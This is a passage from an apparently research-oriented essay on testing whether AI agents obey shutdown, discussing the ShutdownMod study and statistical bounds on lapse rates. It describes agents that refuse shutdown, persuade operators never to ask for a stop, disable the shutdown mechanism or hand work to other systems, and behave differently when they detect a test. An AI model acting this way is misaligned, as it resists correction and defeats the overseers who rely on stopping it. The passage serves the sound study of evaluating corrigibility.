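A stop of this kind counts as obedience, whatever the model decided. *The Law of Stop* makes the related point that resistance in a model's output takes effect only when the surrounding program executes it. For a single process that can't modify its own program, this kind of stop seems a much better way to get obedience than training. It fails if the agent has already disabled the program or handed its work to another system.

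### Testing vigilance and caution

Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that persuaded its operator never to ask for a stop would do perfectly in ShutdownMod. They suggest putting the shutdown mechanism inside the task, so that an agent can tamper with it. This would catch an agent that disables the mechanism, but to catch persuasion, the task would also need a person whose decision to ask for a stop depends on what the agent tells them.

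Random shutdowns can reveal how people would have fared after a stop. They could also test vigilance if the experimenter applies them only when people have decided to let the agent continue. If people with the same information fare worse when the agent continues than when it is shut down, they should have asked for a stop.

Suppose the shop owner lets the agent continue after a reassuring report on 400 days, but the experimenter stops it on 200 of them. If the agent sends such reports every day, and the owner loses 3 on a bad day, the owner averages −1 on days the agent continues and 0 on days it is stopped. This gap is about seven times its standard error, so 400 days are more than enough to detect it.

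Subtler lapses are much harder to find. No two people have the same information, so the experimenter must group similar cases, and a group can do well on average even if some of its members should have stopped the agent. The experimenter also needs a measure of how people fared, and people's own ratings may be unreliable if the agent has influenced them.

The results would apply only to people who pay about as much attention as the participants. *The Law of Stop* mentions exercises in which models undermined human oversight, and says they succeeded as much because evaluators grew inattentive and trusting as because the models were skilled. An hour-long test probably wouldn't show what happens after months of reassuring reports.

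To test caution, an experimenter would stop the agent at random moments and follow the people who relied on it for as long as the stop affects them. A third group that never had the agent could provide the neutral level. Replayed tasks can't give this evidence, because nobody depends on them any more. For a system that controls an electricity network, the experimenter would have to use a simulator or a planned drill.

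### Testing for probability one

A single clear refusal shows that a policy doesn't obey with probability one. All seven models in ShutdownMod fail this standard because none complied in every test. Language models usually pick their words at random from a distribution that gives almost every continuation some chance. A model may therefore never reach probability one through its own choices, but a program that ends the run can come much closer.

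A clean record shows only that failures are rare in conditions like those of the test. If n independent tests produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Four of the models had no failures in their 3,000 SWE-chat tests, which would put the rate below about 0.1% if the tests were independent. But those tests came from only 50 sessions, and responses within a session may be similar. If each session amounts to one independent test, the upper limit is about 6%.

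The limit also assumes that the agent behaves the same way outside the test. A model that stops only when it detects signs of a test could pass all of these tests. Biyani and colleagues had two other language models estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. For SWE-chat, the average estimate rose from 0.43 to 0.79 when the transcript included the shutdown exchange. For the two benchmarks, it was above 0.9 even without the exchange.

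The more harm a lapse can do, the rarer lapses need to be. The average loss from lapses is at most qK, where q is the chance of a lapse and K is the worst loss. If K is 1,000, guaranteeing an average loss below 0.01 requires q to be below 1 in 100,000. Showing that takes about 300,000 independent tests without a lapse. Those tests would have to cover the person as well as the agent, because q includes the chance that the person doesn't ask for a stop when they should.
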